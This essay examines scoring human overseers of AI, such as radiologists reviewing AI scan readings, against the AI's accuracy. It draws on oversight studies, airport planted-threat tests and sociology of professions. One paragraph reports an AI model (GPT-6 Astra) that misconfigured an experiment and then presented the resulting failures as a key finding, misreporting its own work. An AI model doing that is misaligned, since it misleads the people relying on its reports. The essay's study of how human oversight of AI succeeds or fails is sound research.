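# Will human overseers accept being scored against the AI systems they supervise?

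## What it means to score an overseer against an AI

Human oversight of AI means giving a person, the overseer, authority to approve, correct or reject what an AI system produces. The European Union's AI Act requires an overseer for high-risk systems, and many organisations treat overseers as the last safeguard against an AI's mistakes.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital where an AI tool reads CT scans of the head for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist reviews the result and either accepts the AI's answer or overrides it with a different one. Software records the diagnoses so that a senior radiologist can audit them. The hospital could go further by waiting until each patient's later course showed who had been bleeding, then counting the AI's errors and the radiologist's. Suppose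 that over 1,000 scans the AI alone would have been wrong on 40, and the reports the radiologist signed were wrong on 50. The hospital would then have evidence that this radiologist's review had made the results worse.

Scoring an overseer against the AI means recording the overseer's decisions and comparing their accuracy with the AI's on the same cases. The scorer marks both against a reference answer, the answer that counts as correct, which here comes from the patient's later course and not from the AI. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI and turns out to be right therefore gains by it. An agreement rate is a cruder measure because it counts how often the doctor went along with the AI, so good overrides lower it just as bad ones do. The overseer's value added is the accuracy of the AI with its overseer minus the accuracy of the AI alone. In the invented hospital it is minus one percentage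 point.

Experts have the authority to check AI output because other people trust their judgment. Scoring them tests that judgment, case by case, against the system they are supposed to check.

### Advice, overruling and grading

Discussions of AI in expert work often fail to distinguish three arrangements that place different demands on the expert. In one, the AI advises the expert, as when it marks a scan and the radiologist decides. The radiologist can ignore the marks, and nobody needs to find out afterwards whether the AI or the radiologist was right.

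If the AI can overrule the radiologist, the hospital sends any scan the AI rates above a certain probability of haemorrhage straight to the emergency team, whatever the radiologist thinks. The radiologist loses the decision in those cases, but their reputation need not suffer, because the hospital can enforce the rule without recording who was right.

Grading overseers doesn't change who makes the decisions. A radiologist still signs the report and can still reject what the AI found. But grading builds up a record of the radiologist's grades, which an employer, an insurer or a patient's lawyer may one day want to read.

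A doctor who accepts advice from an AI has not agreed to be graded against its record. Advice gives the doctor more information without threatening their standing, whereas a poor grade can lose them a promotion or their job. Scoring also gives overseers a reason to defer to the AI, because overriding it puts their own record at risk, while accepting a wrong answer leaves them looking no worse than the AI.

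The American Medical Association welcomes advice from AI but opposes replacing physicians with it. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports on a framework the association released with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026. The framework holds that technology will change individual tasks while physicians keep their lasting responsibilities, including clinical judgment and stewardship of the technology. John Whyte, the association's chief executive, told Owens that AI tools "augment what the practice of medicine is" and added, "It's an art." Being graded is different from being advised or replaced, and someone who thinks of medicine as an art may use AI every day and still object to a numerical score.

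Whyte also doubted that performing a diagnostic test counts as practicing medicine. This objection has some force against ranking doctors by their diagnostic accuracy, since a diagnosis is only part of what a patient needs. It is weaker against scoring doctors on how they oversee an AI's diagnoses, because the diagnosis is what they sign in that role.

Owens notes that a discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration considered assessing medical devices built on generative AI much as the medical profession evaluates physicians. If regulators come to examine the AI by methods designed for doctors, comparing the two will take little extra work.

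### Why an institution would want the score

The most obvious reason to score overseers is to learn whether they catch the AI's errors. Gaube and colleagues review evidence that overseers miss inaccurate outputs, fail to intervene effectively when they notice them, and sometimes add errors and biases of their own. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so.

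Asking overseers how well they perform is a poor way to find out. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people who supervised AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed flat from task to task while their success at finding defects varied substantially. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. In both studies, a manager who relied on activity logs or staff confidence would have been wrongly reassured.

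An institution might also use scores to choose its overseers. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a senior radiologist does the audit. Seniority is a reasonable starting criterion, but diagnosing patients well and noticing an AI's mistakes may be different skills, and *Looks Fine to Me* found patterns in oversight that were specific to individuals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases where the AI's answer is known to be wrong, and the same cases would also be a good way to test candidates for the role.

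That book's second recommendation is hard to reconcile with the first use of such a test, which is promotion. It is that overseers judged by throughput, the number of cases they get through, should not have their careers suffer for overriding the AI. An accuracy score is a better measure than throughput because it can reward a correct override. But an institution that picks its overseers by score still counts every wrong override against their careers.

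Human review is also expensive, and someone has to decide when it can stop. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems across 26 domains, in which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation. It also describes a measure called READY, which estimates how much of a system's work people must review for the whole to reach a chosen level of reliability. Two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy without human help, but to reach the same 76% target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A manager therefore can't determine the right amount of review from the AI's accuracy alone and has to measure the people and the AI together.

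Some authors already expect the answer to be that human review should end. In a *JAMA* opinion piece described by Owens, former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel and his co-authors argue that AI is or soon will be better than doctors at providing health care, and that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse. They expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for some medical workflows, maybe many, by 2030. A hospital that wanted to check this argument and forecast on its own wards would need the kind of score described here.

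*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops that suggest what an overseer's job might look like after such a finding. Participants had 20 minutes to check the work of an autonomous marking system. The researchers told them in the instructions that people "are not able to increase the accuracy of the AI systems", and that university examination regulations required a human check anyway. The scenario was staged, but any overseer whose measured value added is zero could end up in the same position, still required to check the AI's work after the reason for checking is gone.

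An overseer may happily help with a measurement that will improve how the AI is checked, but resist the same measurement if they could lose their job because of it.

### Where AI stands against experts in late 2026

How threatening a score is depends a good deal on who would win. Two results from the autumn of 2026 point in opposite directions.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the first on 22 October, alongside a paper in *Science*. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question the patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses, as a panel of doctors might. Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe the benchmark in *SDBench*. The system being evaluated sees a short case summary that does not reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests one turn at a time. A program called the gatekeeper answers from the full text of the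 case and supplies a realistic invented result when the case does not contain the one requested. When the system commits to a diagnosis, a judge compares it with the true one on a five-point scale, and a four or five counts as correct. The benchmark also adds up the cost of the tests.

The hardest cases were detailed ones from the Massachusetts General Hospital, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of 304 such cases. Generalist physicians got 22% right without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search. On cases from American emergency department records, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

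The size of that lead calls for caution because the comparison left out specialists, and specialists or whole teams normally handle cases as hard as those in the journal. Access to references alone moved the doctors' score by 14 points, so a good part of any such gap depends on their working conditions. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Still, the AI led by 33 points on the emergency cases, which are much closer to a generalist's ordinary work.

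The study did not test oversight, because the physicians and the AI worked separately. Its result gives the accuracy of each alone, but does not show whether a physician checking MAI-DxO would have caught some of its errors in the remaining 17% or overturned correct answers. The comparison will also change as the AI improves. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that much of the system's improvement came from better underlying models, and that Microsoft's coordination added to it. A doctor who matches the AI this year may therefore fall behind it next year without having become any worse.

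Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, in October, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used the same list of requirements they would apply to an employee, and only a score of 100% would make it fine to automate a task (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models had also failed to meet the employee standard, including the two that top Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

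One of the October failures shows why an overseer is needed. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up might well have believed it. Hong and colleagues say that a human would have to find and fix each such mistake before the work was usable. But they also removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch has partly automated that step. Overseers elsewhere can expect the same sequence, in which someone measures a task, finds the AI good enough and reduces the human's part in it.

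The two results contradict each other less than they seem to, because the tasks are graded differently. Each medical case has a diagnosis on file, and a judge can compare any answer with it. Epoch's tasks have no such answer, so experienced people decide what good work is. The employee standard is the top of the scale, so a model can reach it but cannot visibly exceed it. Hong and colleagues also point out that benchmarks often stick to tasks that are easy to grade, and that the models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. If that pattern holds, institutions will find it easiest to score overseers on the work where AI is most likely to outperform them.

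### Two questions and the evidence for them

Even if overseers accept being scored, they could change how they work in ways that make the scores useless. The easiest change is deference, accepting the AI's answer without an independent check. An overseer who always defers will match the AI's accuracy exactly but catch none of its errors. Overseers who can choose their cases may also avoid the hard ones. Deference is harder to notice than outright refusal because a deferring overseer still signs every report.

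There is little direct evidence on either question. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual argument or controlled studies, largely of artificial checking tasks. Controlled studies can measure how often volunteers miss errors, but the volunteers have no licence, reputation or job at stake, so the results reveal little about how a working professional would react to being graded.

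Most of the evidence is by analogy. Clinical psychologists, surgeons, judges, umpires and radiologists have all been compared with a formula, a published table, a camera or a colleague, and some fought it for decades. Their careers were at stake, so their reactions are more informative than study volunteers'. The analogy is imperfect because most of them did not supervise the rival or standard they were compared with. An AI's overseer has the authority to reject the AI's work, and each rejection counts toward the overseer's score.

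## How an overseer's score is calculated and who decides the right answer

A hospital that records its radiologists' decisions can calculate at least three scores for each radiologist: accuracy without seeing the AI's answer, rate of agreement with the AI, and value added.

Value added depends on three quantities. Let p be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that the overseer wrongly overturns. Then

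value added = pc − (1 − p)f

An AI with p = 5% makes 50 errors on 1,000 scans, and an overseer with c = 40% fixes 20 of them. If f = 5%, the overseer also spoils an average of 47.5 of the AI's 950 correct answers, and accuracy falls from 95% to 92.25%. If f = 1%, the overseer spoils only 9.5, and accuracy rises to 96.05%. The break-even point is f = 2.1%, so this overseer lowers accuracy unless they leave almost 98% of the AI's correct answers alone. If the AI improves to p = 1% and c stays the same, the break-even point falls to about 0.4%, and the same overseer with f = 1% would lower accuracy instead of raising it.

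The table shows three invented radiologists who each review those 1,000 scans, deciding only whether there is bleeding or not.

| Radiologist | Accuracy alone | Agreement with the AI | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diaz, who always follows their own reading | 92.25% | 93.25% | −2.75 points |
| Lund, who overrides only when confident | 88% | 97.05% | +1.05 points |
| Marsh, who accepts everything | 80% | 100% | 0 |

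Diaz is the best diagnostician of the three when working without the AI, followed by Lund and then Marsh. Ranking them by agreement with the AI reverses that order, and ranking them by value added puts Lund first and Diaz last. Marsh catches none of the AI's errors, but Marsh's signed reports are 95% accurate, which is higher than Diaz's.

There is some evidence that ability alone and ability with an AI are distinct in real people too. Riedl and Weidmann, whose work is summarised in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), estimated both and found that they were statistically distinct traits. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024) found that radiologists' accuracy without AI poorly predicted how much they gained from it, although the better readers generally remained better with AI. A hospital could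 therefore learn something about a candidate overseer from a diagnostic exam, but not how much their review would add.

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses the same accounting for software that overrides a majority vote among AI answers. It multiplies the override rate by the difference between the share of overrides that correct a wrong answer and the share that replace a right one with a wrong one. When only two answers are possible, every override does one or the other, so an overseer helps if more than half of their overrides are right. About 68% of Lund's overrides are right, compared with 30% of Diaz's.

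Cases in which the overseer accepted the AI's answer cannot affect value added, so the hospital needs the right answer only for the overrides, about 30 for Lund and 68 for Diaz. But if it checks only those, it won't learn how many of the AI's errors the overseer accepted.

Value added in this form counts all errors equally, whereas Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Suppose that all the AI's errors are missed bleeds and that missing a bleed is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Diaz's 20 corrections then outweigh the 47.5 false alarms by about four to one, making Diaz a valuable overseer, so whoever sets that weight has a large say in who passes.

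### Do people usually add value?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). A hospital that only compared its radiologists with and without AI would see an improvement, but might never find out that the AI alone would have done even better.

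The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), so the person's value added was negative. One set of experiments found both patterns with the same interface and participant pool. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI also scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

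In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as an overseer does. But the participants included crowdworkers and students as well as doctors, and some experiments estimated accuracy from as few as 15 images. The results also varied so much that the average poorly predicts the result at any particular hospital.

Newer experiments with generative AI show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read these experiments, and by 26 October the agents had extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI by itself, a measurement needed to calculate value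 added.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked at why the gains are so small. They gave the same questions to volunteers and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The AI was right on 68.9% of questions and the volunteers' majority answer on 49.9%. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9%. Sending questions to people when the AI was unsure raised accuracy to just 69.3%, partly because the AI's confidence was a poor guide to its errors.

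They then showed volunteers the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions it was least confident about. The volunteers' accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The answers were useful to the volunteers, but this wasn't oversight, because people improved mainly by adopting correct answers.

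The screen display also affects overseers' scores. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with different kinds of help from an AI. Showing them only the evidence the AI had gathered raised their accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% on claims the AI had judged correctly, and did not lower it on claims the AI had misjudged. Other displays led people to rely on the AI too much. Two equally able overseers could therefore earn different scores if their employers bought different software.

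A re-analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found tentative evidence of better results in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with gains when people also got this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. If that holds at work, overseers who see their results case by case may get better at the job, which gives them a reason to want to be scored.

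### Choosing the reference answer

All these calculations assume that somebody knows the right answer. Ball-tracking cameras provide a nearly definitive one in tennis, but in most expert work an institution has to choose an authority to decide what is correct. That choice can determine whether the overseer or the AI scores higher.

An expert panel keeps the decision inside the profession, but it is expensive and its answers depend on who sits on it. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims in which the researchers could not produce a credible set of correct choices for this reason. A panel is especially problematic once the AI is better than the experts, because it will mark some of the AI's correct answers as errors, and an overseer who shares the panel's mistakes will get credit for "correcting" those answers.

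Using the AI's own answers as the reference is easy but defeats the purpose. It sets p to zero by definition, so value added becomes −f, every override counts as a mistake, and only complete deference earns a perfect score. Using a second AI as the judge would be less circular. Vaccaro and colleagues used one to audit their automated review, but warned that agreement between the two did not establish accuracy, since models from different families can still make similar errors. An overseer who caught an error that both systems made would lose marks, even though such errors are where a human check is most needed.

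Scoring overseers against later outcomes, such as whether the patient turned out to be bleeding, means that neither the profession nor the AI decides the right answer. But outcomes can take months to appear, and they reflect luck as well as judgment. A doctor may reasonably send home patients with a 1% risk of bleeding, and about one in a hundred of them will bleed. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* accepts outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, for example that the decision maker had enough information to learn the true probabilities. Luck largely averages out over thousands of cases, but a disciplinary hearing may concern a single case.

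### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Many outcomes are never observed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made small loans and wanted to compare an AI with its loan officers. If an officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the company could check whether the borrower repaid, but if the officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, it couldn't check because no loan was made.

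The selective labels problem arises when the decision being scored determines which outcomes become visible, and the visible cases are not a random sample. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with judges' bail decisions. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) covers a medical version, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery anyone can observe. It scores the known cases normally and asks experts to guess the rest, but those guesses have the same weaknesses as a panel's judgments.

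The missing outcomes come from the overseer's overrides, the only cases that affect value added. Suppose a loan officer reviews 1,000 applications and refuses 60 that the AI would have approved. Those refusals add six percentage points to accuracy if all 60 applicants would have defaulted, and subtract six if all 60 would have repaid. That 12-point range is about three times the difference between Diaz and Lund.

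It also gives the officer a reason to be strict. If the officer approves a loan against the AI's advice, a default can show that the decision was wrong, but a refused loan has no repayment record that could show the refusal was a mistake. D'Amour notes that the lender loses money on a bad loan, while the applicant is harmed by a wrongful refusal.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial way around this. A person makes every decision but sees the AI's recommendation only in randomly selected cases. If the recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision, comparing the two groups of cases gives the difference in error rates between people with and without AI, even though neither error rate is known. The method gives only a range for comparisons with the AI acting alone, which are needed to calculate value added.

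### Planting errors

An institution can avoid waiting for outcomes by creating cases whose answers it already knows. Airports have done this for decades. A system called threat image projection inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on that rate.

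In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,199,838 planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. A screener whose detection rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. The scores therefore measure a real skill, but they overstate it, because screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the planted images.

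Part of the reason may be that some of the planted threats look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners examine images with and without threats. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an unnatural angle to the other items, and screeners found it more easily. They estimate that without these giveaways the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The effect is small, and airports can reduce it by choosing better images.

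More seriously for anyone copying the method, it measured c but not f. The airport's system recorded whether screeners caught planted threats, but gave no usable count of false alarms, because many of the bags they stopped contained other forbidden items, such as large bottles of liquid. Diaz and Lund, who both have c = 40%, would get the same result on such a test. A hospital that planted wrong AI answers would also have to include cases where the AI was known to be right, and to stop any planted error from reaching a patient.

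Planting errors also changes the behaviour it measures. People are more likely to miss things that rarely occur, and airports use planted threats partly to keep screeners alert. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies this finding to AI. As a system becomes more accurate, its errors become rarer and human inspectors miss a larger share of them. The earlier break-even of 0.4% assumed that c would stay at 40% as the AI improved. If c fell to 20%, the overseer would break even when overturning just 0.2% of the AI's correct answers.

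### How many cases a score needs

Scores are also imprecise when AI errors are rare. Lund reviewed 1,000 scans, in which the AI made 50 errors, and corrected 20 of them. The 95% confidence interval for Lund's true correction rate runs from about 28% to 54%. If the AI had made only ten errors and Lund had corrected four, the interval would run from 17% to 69%. Lund's value added of 1.05 points has an interval from about zero to 2.1, so even 1,000 scans are barely enough to show that Lund helps. Diaz's interval is entirely below zero, so 1,000 scans are enough to show that Diaz does harm.

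Buser and colleagues calculated how many planted threats a screener must see before an airport can reliably compare that screener's score with others. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. Testing guidelines recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for a first impression, and at least 0.8, ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for the individual. Reaching 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 took an average of 125, 214 and 481 planted threats. A typical screener saw 345 in six months, a common interval for airport performance reviews, so the typical screener's score was reliable enough to justify extra training but fell short of the ideal standard.

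The scores became less useful as the screeners improved. More screeners scored near the maximum, and the real differences between them shrank. By the last six months, reaching a reliability of 0.9 took 728 planted threats, more than any screener had seen.

If overseers of AI differ from one another about as much as those screeners did, a hospital would need to watch each overseer handle 214 AI errors for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.8. Each overseer would have to review 4,280 cases if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, or 21,400 if it is wrong 1% of the time. The hospital may well have replaced the AI by then. Of these methods, only planting errors can produce enough of them quickly.

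Scores based on many cases can still mislead if overseers get different kinds of cases. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *READY or Not* that when an AI sends reviewers only the cases it is unsure of, those cases may be unusually hard, and the reviewers' success rate depends on how unsure the AI must be before it sends one. Their READY measure requires the lower end of the confidence interval, not just the estimate, to clear the target. If nobody has measured the reviewers' success rate, the analyst must state the rate they assume and can report the lowest rate at which the system would still pass. If a hospital applied the confidence interval rule to individuals, it could not promote Lund for adding value based on 1,000 scans.

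## Why professions defend judgment against measurement

Even if a hospital could score its radiologists precisely, it would still need them to accept the result. The sociologists Andrew Abbott and Eliot Freidson and the historian Theodore Porter have explained why professionals often refuse to accept such scores. Their work predicts who will object, what form the objection will take and when the objection will fail, although they weren't writing about AI oversight.

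### What makes a profession's hold on its work secure

*The System of Professions* (Abbott, 1988) describes professions as competitors for jurisdiction, the recognised right to control a kind of work. Abbott divides that work into diagnosis, treatment and inference. In diagnosis, a professional classifies a client's trouble as a problem the profession knows, as when a radiologist identifies a bright patch on a scan as a haemorrhage. Treatment is the action the professional takes or prescribes. Inference is the reasoning from diagnosis to treatment when the diagnosis alone doesn't settle what to do.

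In Abbott's account, a profession's jurisdiction is most secure when its work needs a moderate amount of inference. If each diagnosis leads straight to a standard treatment, the work becomes routine and an employer can give it to someone lower-paid. If every case calls for reasoning that the profession can't explain, clients start to wonder whether it has any expertise. *The system of professions*, a 2019 review that shares the book's title, cites Abbott's example of library cataloguing, which was an esoteric skill until librarians codified it and the work passed to lower-grade clerical staff.

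Professions face a similar trade-off over how measurable their results are. Clear results let a profession show that its treatments work, but they also let outsiders judge it and rivals prove that they do better. If nobody can measure the results, the profession avoids these comparisons, but clients have less reason to believe in it. Reading head scans for bleeding is vulnerable in both respects, because an AI can easily repeat the reasoning thousands of times, even if the reasoning is hard, and the patient's later course shows who was right.

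Professions claim the right to control certain kinds of work, and they make that claim to the public, in law and in the workplace. Legal boundaries between professions are precise and change slowly, but they blur in a busy workplace, where an experienced nurse may do work that the law reserves for doctors. An overseer's score is first used in the workplace, where it may affect only who gets which shifts. If a newspaper or a court obtains the score, it becomes evidence about whether the profession deserves its legal privileges.

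Abbott calls the outcomes of these contests "settlements". A profession may win full control of the work, or it may control a subordinate occupation, as doctors traditionally controlled nurses. Two professions may divide the tasks or the clients between them. One may keep authority over the theory while others do the practical work, as psychiatrists did for a time with psychotherapy. In a weaker settlement, a profession has only an advisory role, commenting on work that another controls.

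Human oversight of AI currently looks most like subordination of the AI, since it prepares an answer and the doctor signs it. If a hospital found that its doctors' value added was negative, it would have an argument for letting the AI decide and the doctors advise. Software can't hold jurisdiction, but its developers can ask regulators to let it work unsupervised, and nurses or pharmacists who use it can ask to do work that only doctors may do now. Even a doctor who expects to score well therefore has a reason to worry about the average score for doctors.

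Professions can also change what counts as their work. *The professions as an object of study* quotes Abbott's claim that "only a knowledge system governed by abstractions can redefine its problems and tasks"; his examples were medicine's takeover of alcoholism and obesity. The same ability lets a profession give up a task on which it scores badly and present something else as its real work. However, the 2019 review notes that Abbott's theory has a great many variables and no formula for weighting them, so it can indicate where professions will fight over work but not who will win.

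### Who judges and who gets judged

Freidson (1989), in *Theory and the Professions*, defines a profession as an occupation whose members control recruitment, training and the work they do. Full control also requires a rule or custom that only members may supervise and evaluate the work, so the profession has to stop clients and managers from judging it by their own criteria. The profession can't enforce this itself, so it must persuade those who can, above all the state. Professional leaders argue that the work is too complex for lay people to evaluate and that the public can trust members to discipline one another.

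Scoring against an AI weakens that argument, because a manager can understand a table of errors without knowing how to read a scan. Freidson thought that professions rarely, if ever, perform as well as they claim, and that they become less able to resist pressure as the public notices the gap. He thought their privileges nonetheless change slowly, partly because the evidence is ambiguous. A reliable score would remove some of that ambiguity.

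It also matters who the clients are, because a few organised and powerful clients can dictate how professionals work, while scattered individuals mostly can't. Freidson cites a study of Chicago lawyers in which the prestigious lawyers who served large corporations had less power over their clients than those who served individuals and small businesses. By the same reasoning, a radiologist has more to fear from one large insurer that demands scores than from thousands of patients who would each like to see them.

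A profession under outside pressure may also divide internally. In *The Reorganization of the Medical Profession* (1985), Freidson disputed the common view that American doctors were simply losing control to corporations and government. Outsiders wanted formal standards, but they needed doctors to write and administer them. Medicine could therefore keep control by splitting into an elite and a rank and file. Academic doctors produce the standards, doctors in management enforce them, and ordinary practitioners work under them. The profession still governs itself, but the individual doctor has less discretion. Guidelines that specialty societies write for their members are one example.

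The people who negotiate how overseers are scored may not be the people who get scored. A radiologists' association might accept scoring if its own experts chose the reference answers. But the radiologists being scored could keep objecting, or quietly stop overriding the AI.

### Why some experts choose to be bound by numbers

Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) examines why experts ever give up their judgment for fixed numerical rules. He argues that they usually do so out of weakness. Experts can rely on discretion when others trust them, but those who face powerful and suspicious outsiders adopt rules that anyone can check, because a rule protects them from the charge of bias.

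Porter's best-known case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and harbours. The Flood Control Act of 1936 required the benefits of a flood control project to exceed its costs. At first the Corps had considerable freedom to decide what counted as a benefit. But railways and electric utilities that stood to lose business attacked its figures, and two rival federal bodies, the Bureau of Reclamation and the Department of Agriculture, used their own methods, which could produce different results for the same river. The agencies spent years negotiating common rules and published a joint manual in 1950. Porter concludes that these disputes did much more to make cost-benefit analysis strict than engineers' growing belief in economic theory.

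Porter contrasts them with Victorian Britain's actuaries, who calculated for a living. In 1853 a parliamentary committee wanted a standard way to tell whether a life insurance company was sound, and leading actuaries told it that no formula could replace an experienced actuary's judgment. They accepted the use of numbers but objected to a procedure that would let other people use them without an actuary.

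Overseers of AI may differ in the same way. A newly qualified radiologist might welcome the AI's answer as a rule that protects them from blame, where the head of department would override it. A hospital that heard no complaints from its junior staff could mistake their deference to the AI for acceptance of the scoring.

### Predictions

If Abbott, Freidson and Porter are right, then when outsiders have measured experts, the record should show the following:

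- The strongest resistance comes from secure, high-status experts whom outsiders measure on the central part of their work. Experts with less authority give in sooner, and some ask for the measure as protection.
- Leaders who will design or run the measure accept it more readily than the practitioners it grades.
- Resistance takes three forms. Professionals may block the measure, by preventing anyone from collecting or publishing it. They may try to control it, by choosing the reference answer, the adjustment for difficult cases or who sees the results. Or they may redefine their work, conceding the measured task and locating their expertise in something the score leaves out. Blocking should be most common while the profession has the power to do it.
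- Resistance gives way when an outsider with money or legal power insists, or when the public can see the errors for itself. Proof that the measure is accurate isn't enough.

The last prediction is the riskiest, because there is a much simpler explanation for resistance, namely that many measures are bad.

### Resistance as a fair response to bad measures

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji makes this case from medicine's history of trying to improve quality. Ranji recalls that hospitals measured processes, such as whether staff took a recommended step, in the hope that better processes would make patients healthier. Some of those processes were strongly linked to better outcomes, but others came into wide use on weak evidence, and the measures often left out trust, communication and unintended harm. Ranji fears that people evaluating AI will repeat the mistake,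 and cites a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failures.

A doctor defending the profession's control over its work may use the same words as a doctor pointing out a real flaw in a measure, but their later behavior can help distinguish them. We would expect doctors concerned about flaws to name specific faults, drop the objection once those are fixed, and be just as critical of poor measures that their own profession runs. Those defending control would be more likely to find a new objection after each repair and to tolerate crude measures that the profession controls.

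*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), published in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, concedes that the tests on which AI beats people don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. But it compares them to physicians' licensing and board examinations, which also test reasoning apart from the rest of the job. Doctors have long accepted those examinations, which their own profession largely sets, as evidence of competence. That makes it harder to dismiss a similar test as meaningless when an AI outscores people on it. Still, the examinations only check whether a doctor meets a minimum standard. A doctor could reasonably think them adequate for that but too crude to rank colleagues or to decide who may overrule a machine.

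### Organised medicine in 2026

The article on autonomous AI that Emanuel and co-authors published in *JAMA* in August 2026 directly challenged American doctors. According to Owens, they consider generative AI equal or superior to doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, selecting tests, prescribing treatments and managing chronic diseases. Together, these tasks cover all three parts of Abbott's scheme.

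*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) cites a 2023 randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days under standard care. Emanuel and co-authors acknowledge that most of the other evidence comes from simulated examinations. Two of the co-authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has investments in that company and in OpenAI.

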